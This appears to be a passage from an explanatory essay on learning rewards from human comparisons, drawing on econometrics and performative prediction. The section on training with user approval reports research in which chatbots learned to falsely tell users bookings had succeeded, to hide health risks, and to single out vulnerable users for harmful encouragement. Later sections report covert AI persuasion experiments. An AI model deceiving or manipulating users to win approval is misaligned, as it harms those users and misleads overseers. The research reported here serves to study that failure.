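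### Fresh responses and fresh comparisons

A developer can train on a fixed set of comparisons (offline training) or keep generating responses from the current policy and labelling them (online training). *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares the two when both start from the same human comparisons. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), online training produced policies with higher win rates, and using larger models did not close the gap. The offline policies were better at classifying which of two responses was preferred but worse at writing good ones.

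In this comparison, the online method's labels came from a preference model trained on the original dataset, so fresh responses added no new information from raters. Labeling those responses could improve the policy by correcting it on responses it was likely to give, but it could not narrow the identified set. If the preference model overrated $y_3$, a policy that produced $y_3$ more often would receive the same wrong label more often.

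New comparisons from raters narrow the set. If raters compare $y_3$ with $y_1$ and their votes imply that $y_3$ is worse by 0.2, the improvement over always giving $y_2$ is exactly $0.4-0.2q$. A single number replaces an interval up to 1.6 wide, and the developer learns to avoid $y_3$. Training can then move towards another response that nobody has compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

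Comparing only responses that the current policy writes can also leave errors in the reward model uncorrected. If the reward model wrongly gives a good response a low score, the policy stops producing that response, and raters never get the chance to correct the score. Rawat and Rust describe a similar tension in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the standard guarantee for the Q-learning algorithm requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, including actions that look worse.

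### When the ranking depends on the pairs

If one reward explains all the votes, the choice of pairs affects which rewards are in the identified set but cannot make the true reward leave it. When no reward explains all the votes, because raters disagree or overlook things, the set under the Bradley–Terry model is empty. Developers fit a reward anyway, and the design then determines which one they get. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, with unlimited data, the fit minimises

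$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} \widetilde P(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

where $\widetilde P(y,y')$ is how often the pair appears and the KL divergence is between the actual and the fitted vote. The result is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the votes, but "closest" gives most weight to the pairs that the developer happened to collect.

The earlier result about Borda scores shows what this does to a ranking. When the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $D$, and each response has its own score, the best fit satisfies

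$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]\qquad\text{for every response } y.$$

Halpern and colleagues derive this by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its chance of beating a random draw from $D$. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so ranking responses by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The Borda score depends on $D$, so a developer who draws candidates from a different distribution may get a different ranking from the same raters.

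In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The table shows what happens when the developer adds a paraphrase that raters treat exactly like the original.

| Responses compared | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 64% | B |
| A, B, C and a paraphrase of A | 57% | 56% | A |
| A, B, C and a paraphrase of B | 60% | 59% | A |
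| A, B, C and a paraphrase of C | 60% | 72% | B |

Adding a copy of B moves B below A, although no rater has changed their mind. B led because of its large wins over C, which now make up a smaller share of its comparisons.

Language models often produce near-duplicates, giving the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each response according to how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. In the example, B and its paraphrase would each count half, and B would return to first place. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity between responses, and some measures treat two answers as close even when they differ by the word "not".

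Training can produce the same reversal without any duplicates. If the developer draws both responses in a pair from the current policy, B ranks above A as long as C makes up more than about 26% of the policy's responses. Suppose A, B and C are equally common at first. The first fit ranks C last, so training makes C rarer. Once C's share falls below about 26%, a fit to new votes ranks A above B.

Developers also change the design when they construct pairs to make the preference clear. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets that pair the best of several responses with either a random one or the worst. The two methods use the same loss but weight the pairs differently. If a single true reward determines which response is best, both approximately recover its ranking, even though the votes no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Open Problems in Differentiable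 Social Choice* (2026) calls such choices "ballot design", a term that also covers the instructions to raters and the set of responses they see. Developers may need to justify these choices, as election officials would if they chose the candidates and the wording of the ballot.

### What econometrics already offers

Economists have also studied what data to collect. In 2017, Dominitz and Manski asked how to divide a budget between more data and better data. The answer can strongly favour better data, as the skipped-comparison example shows. When 20% of raters skip, the midpoint of the bounds on A's win rate can be wrong by 0.10 even with unlimited raters, which is a squared error of 0.01. If the developer pays raters enough that everyone answers, the expected squared error is at most $0.25/n$ with $n$ raters. So 26 raters who all answer give a better worst-case guarantee than any number of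 raters when a fifth of them skip.

Economists also run adaptive experiments, which use early results to decide what to test next. In 2021, Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann published a method for choosing the best of several treatments by running an experiment in waves. Later waves assign more people to the treatments that could still be the best. A developer who stops collecting votes on clearly poor responses is doing something similar.

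Adaptive data collection can bias simple estimates even when everything is point identified. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each is equally likely to win a vote. The developer collects one vote and drops A if it loses, but collects a second vote if it wins. A's recorded win rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5% instead of 50%. Statisticians can correct for this bias when they know the rule that decided which votes to collect, but in reward learning that rule includes a neural network trained on the earlier votes.

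A bigger difference is that an economic experiment usually tries each treatment on a short, fixed list. Random assignment then identifies every average effect, and adaptivity only reduces sampling error. A policy, however, keeps producing responses that were not on any list. To bound their rewards before raters see them, a developer can assume that similar responses have similar rewards, which is the kind of assumption Montiel Olea and colleagues used for a treatment studied in a neighbouring country. If $y_3$ is close enough to $y_1$ that their rewards differ by at most 0.1, a policy that always gives $y_3$ improves on $y_2$ by between 0.3 and 0.5. Without the assumption, the range was −0.6 to 1. The bound is only as credible as the measure of similarity, and training tends to move the policy toward the responses for which that measure is wrong.

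Developers still lack a method that combines these parts. Such a method would have to choose which new responses to show raters based on how much regret the raters' answers could remove, and produce bounds that remain valid when earlier estimates have shaped both the policy and the data. The proof of the ceiling on improvement does not cover this case, because it requires the developer to choose the pairs without any information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work.

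## Where it stops fitting again: raters change in response to training

New questions can shrink the identified set, but training can also change how raters answer the old ones. A rater who has read hundreds of chatbot replies, or has just taken a course on comparing them, may vote differently on a pair they judged a month ago. Econometricians usually define the identified set for a fixed truth and a fixed process for reporting it, but here either can change.

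Write $r_t$ for what raters want in round $t$, $B_t$ for what they believe about the responses, and $F_t$ for the rule that turns both into an answer. The distribution of answers to question $z$ is then

$$p_t(\cdot\mid z)=F_t(z;\,r_t,B_t).$$

Instructions to raters can change $F$, and a system that convinces raters of a false claim changes $B$. In both cases there is still one reward to learn, but the old rater model no longer describes how raters report it. If a system changes what raters want, it changes $r$, and it is then unclear which reward the identified set should contain.

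Votes alone do not show why raters' choices changed. If half of raters preferred A in January and 73% prefer it in June, they may have come to like what A offers, they may believe something new about A, or they may be following a new instruction to look for a quality that A has.

### Teaching raters to follow the rater model

When raters don't fit the rater model, researchers usually look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to change how people answer without changing their rewards.

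They studied how people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that a rater judges each clip by its partial return, the sum of its rewards. The rater might instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. In the earlier cup example, picking up the cup and leaving it both have an immediate reward of 0, so under the partial-return rule raters would split evenly between the two clips. But leaving the cup gives up a possible return of 1.8, so under the regret rule 86% of raters would prefer the clip of picking it up. A developer who wrongly assumed partial return would conclude that picking up the cup has an immediate reward 1.8 higher than leaving it.

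The subjects compared clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The researchers first taught them how the game awards points, and could then check the learned reward against this known true reward. They tried three interventions: showing each clip's partial return or regret, training people to calculate one of these quantities, and changing only the wording of the question. They also tested whether the training carried over to a different game.

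| Intervention | Target rule | People in the group | Did answers fit the rule better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Train, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
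| Train, different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward, but the other two methods are usable in practice. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version meant to encourage the regret rule was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The groups were small, and the researchers judged the last column by comparing learning curves, without a statistical test.

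Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random jumps between tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people focus on expected outcomes, but the question significantly moved answers towards the regret rule.

### Making an assumption true or making data fit it

An economist can make an assumption true by assigning a treatment at random, which guarantees that the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. Training raters can similarly make the rater model correct, if the raters learn to apply the assumed rule to their own rewards. The developer can then rely on the smaller identified set that the model implies.

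A better fit doesn't prove that this has happened. Suppose a developer tells raters always to choose the longer response. A reward model that scores length would then predict their votes almost perfectly, but the votes would contain no information about what the raters want. The experiment showed a milder version of this problem: people trained to use partial return followed that rule more closely than the untrained group, but the reward learned from their answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems with partial return, so making a rater model more accurate doesn't necessarily make the answers more informative.

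The experiment could detect the failure only because the game had a known scoring system. When raters judge tone or politics, nobody has a separate record of their reward function to compare with the learned one. Raters may also adjust their answers without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

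The identified set still has a clear meaning if the developer treats the instructions as part of the question. Votes collected under two wordings can then constrain the same reward, each through its own rater model, as long as the wording changes only the answering rule $F$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting such datasets deliberately. Comparisons by partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons by regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. If no reward fits both datasets, at least one rater model is wrong or the wording changed more than $F$. But if raters in both datasets apply the instructions instead of their own standards, a reward that fits both perfectly still describes only the instructions.

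### Training on users' approval

Some developers train language models on free feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot can learn from such feedback, using language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings.

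In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether they should travel at all. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. More users then went ahead, and their enjoyment raised the ratings they gave later in the conversation.

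The researchers also made only 2% of users in a therapy setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice. A developer could easily miss this in average ratings. Suppose each user approves of 90% of the replies that suit them and 10% of other replies. Targeting the 2% then raises average approval only from 88.4% to 90%.

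The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another language model filtered out harmful booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them.

The simulated users followed fixed prompts, so these results show that training can find weaknesses in feedback, but not that a population's beliefs or wants change over time. Williams and colleagues also call the setting with harmful advice unrealistic. They did not test real users, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led language models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

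A bound on the share of manipulable users gives limited protection. If at most 2% of users approve of replies that harm them, and everyone else approves only of replies that help, the overall approval rate overstates the share of users who benefit by at most 2 percentage points. But all of those vulnerable users could still be harmed.

### How far people move

Two large experiments in 2026 measured how much chatbots can change real people's views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Letting the debaters practise against the AI did not close the gap. The AI lost its advantage over the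 debaters only when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, which cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

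*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during everyday chatbot use. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

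The covert chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. But low exposure does not fully explain the small effect. The third of participants expected to give the chatbot the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as the bottom third and were no more persuaded. Brief remarks in a conversation about something else may be weak arguments. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

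Neither experiment trained a model on participants' feedback, so they measure how far people's attitudes can shift, not how far RLHF shifts them. A paid rater's situation partly resembles each experiment, because raters read replies on assigned topics but normally no one has told the model to persuade them. In another test, which comes closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for covert persuasion and 0.36 for open persuasion, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

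The researchers also had a reward model score the covert and openly persuasive chatbots' replies to the same messages. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on such scores would therefore favour covert persuasion over open persuasion, though this comparison does not show that it would favour covert persuasion over none.

A developer who assumes a limit on how much a system influences raters can bound their later preferences. Suppose 60% of raters preferred A before a new system came into use. If the system moves that share by at most 4 percentage points, A's new win rate lies between 56% and 64%, and A still has the higher fitted reward. If the system could move it by up to 21 points, the win rate lies between 39% and 81%, and the fitted reward gap could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 1.45. These bounds describe what raters will say after exposure, but they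 do not show whether votes change because of new beliefs or new wants, since agreement with a political position can depend on both.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem when they used past data to predict the effects of new government rules. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that their equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new rule changes those expectations and so changes the equations. A model can therefore forecast next quarter accurately and still be useless for predicting the effects of an untried rule.

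One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90% of any lasting change in income and none of a temporary one. If half of the past variation in income was temporary, a regression will show that spending rises by 45 when income rises by 100. An economist who used that figure to predict the effect of a permanent tax cut worth 100 would predict only half of the actual rise in spending, which would be 90. Lucas stressed that the problem was a change in the true equations rather than an error in estimating them, so even unlimited data from before the tax cut would give the wrong prediction.

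The same thing can happen to a reward model. Suppose raters value a correct answer at 5 and an incorrect one at 0 but cannot check the answers themselves. They have noticed that answers with citations are correct 90% of the time and other answers 60% of the time. The expected reward gap is then $5\times 0.3=1.5$, so 82% of raters choose the answer with citations. Training on these votes teaches the policy to add citations to everything, including its guesses. Citations then no longer indicate accuracy, and once raters notice this, the share who choose the answer with citations falls to 50%. Raters still value correctness as much as before, but the score that the reward model learned for citations was correct only under the old policy.

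After this critique, many economists tried to estimate people's underlying preferences separately from their expectations. A developer can do the same for raters. Let $v$ be the value of a correct answer and $d$ the difference in accuracy that raters expect. The original votes determine only the product, $v\,d=1.5$. If the developer asks raters what they expect and learns that $d$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, then $v$ is between 3 and 7.5. This interval remains valid after the policy changes if raters value correct answers as much as before.

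### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. Let $\mathcal D(\phi)$ be the distribution of data that results when a developer uses a model with parameters $\phi$. Retraining repeatedly fits the next model to data that the last one helped to create:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\phi_t)}\,\ell(Z;\phi),$$

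where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces.

A version of their coin-tossing example shows the difference. Suppose a reward model predicts that a share $\tfrac12+\phi$ of raters will prefer formal answers, and that its use makes formal answers more familiar, so the actual share is $\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon\phi$. If $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, 60% of raters would prefer formal answers without the model's influence. A model that predicts 60% raises the actual share to 63%, one that predicts 63% raises it to 63.9%, and repeated retraining settles at about 64.3%.

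At that point, the prediction is exactly right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable if the data it induces cannot refute its optimality. Those data also don't show that the share would have been 60% without the model. Under squared-error loss, the performatively optimal model predicts 75% and pushes the actual share to 67.5%. Its predictions are less accurate on average, but its loss is lower because lopsided votes are easier to predict. Neither stability nor optimality makes the shift in raters' preferences good for them.

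Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If raters instead reject formal answers whenever the model scores them highly and want them whenever it doesn't, retraining can alternate forever. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining does converge, but to the model with the highest possible loss on its own data.

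Bounding how strongly raters respond to the model gives an identified set for what they would have preferred without it. At the stable point, $\phi=0.143$ and $\mu=(1-\varepsilon)\phi$. If the developer knows only that $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 0.3, the uninfluenced share lies between 60% and 64.3%. More votes under the same model would not narrow this range. Data from a second model with a different $\phi$ would let the developer calculate $\varepsilon$ and recover the original 60%.

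This calculation requires the link between the model and the data to stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two times produces the same distribution of data. The assumption fails if raters keep a taste they acquired from an earlier system, because their answers then depend on the order in which they used the systems. The developer would have to model that history or bound its effect.

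### When wants change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study tasks in which an AI system's actions can change its user's reward function. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Each showing is worth −100 under his original reward function and 100 under his later one.

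The best policy depends on which version of Bob counts.

| Reward used to judge the system | Best policy if Bob starts out uninfluenced |
|---|---|
| Bob's reward at each moment | Show him conspiracy theories, if there are more than two steps |
| Bob's reward at the end | Show him conspiracy theories, even if there is only one step |
| Bob's reward at the start | Leave him alone |
| Every reward Bob could have, compared with doing nothing | Leave him alone |

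Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find problems with all of them. They think standard RLHF most resembles judging by the final reward, since raters judge a response after reading it, and it may have influenced them. Judging by the initial reward would lock Bob into conspiracy theories if he believed them when training began. It can also push people away from what they first wanted. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life, so a system that serves his original ambition would make him miserable.

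The last row of the table requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every reward the person could have. Kasy required the same kind of agreement before ranking one option above another. Doing nothing is often the only policy that meets this requirement. That would rule out much of the value of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is partly to change people.

The other decision rules for identified sets fit this problem badly. Suppose the system acts only once and both versions of Bob rate doing nothing at 0. Showing a conspiracy theory has a regret of 100 if the original Bob's ratings count, and doing nothing has a regret of 100 if the later Bob's ratings count. A system that followed minimax regret would toss a coin. Tossing a coin is a defensible hedge when a developer does not know which reward is true, but here the developer knows both rewards exactly. A Bayesian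 who gave each reward a probability of 50% would be deciding how much each version of Bob matters rather than estimating an unknown fact.

Carroll and colleagues note that the formal description of the problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. The same numbers could describe a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the story behind them. A developer can choose to serve the reward Bob had on a particular date, and that reward has a well-defined identified set. Later feedback can narrow the set if the developer can bound how much Bob has changed since then, but no feedback can establish that the developer chose the right date.

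Data can help answer the narrower question of how people would have changed without the system. Nobody can observe this for a person who used it, but a randomly chosen control group, like the one Velez and colleagues used, can identify the average difference the system made. If users of a tutoring system come to enjoy mathematics more than the control group does, the comparison shows that the system changed what they want, but the developer still has to decide whether to count that as a benefit.
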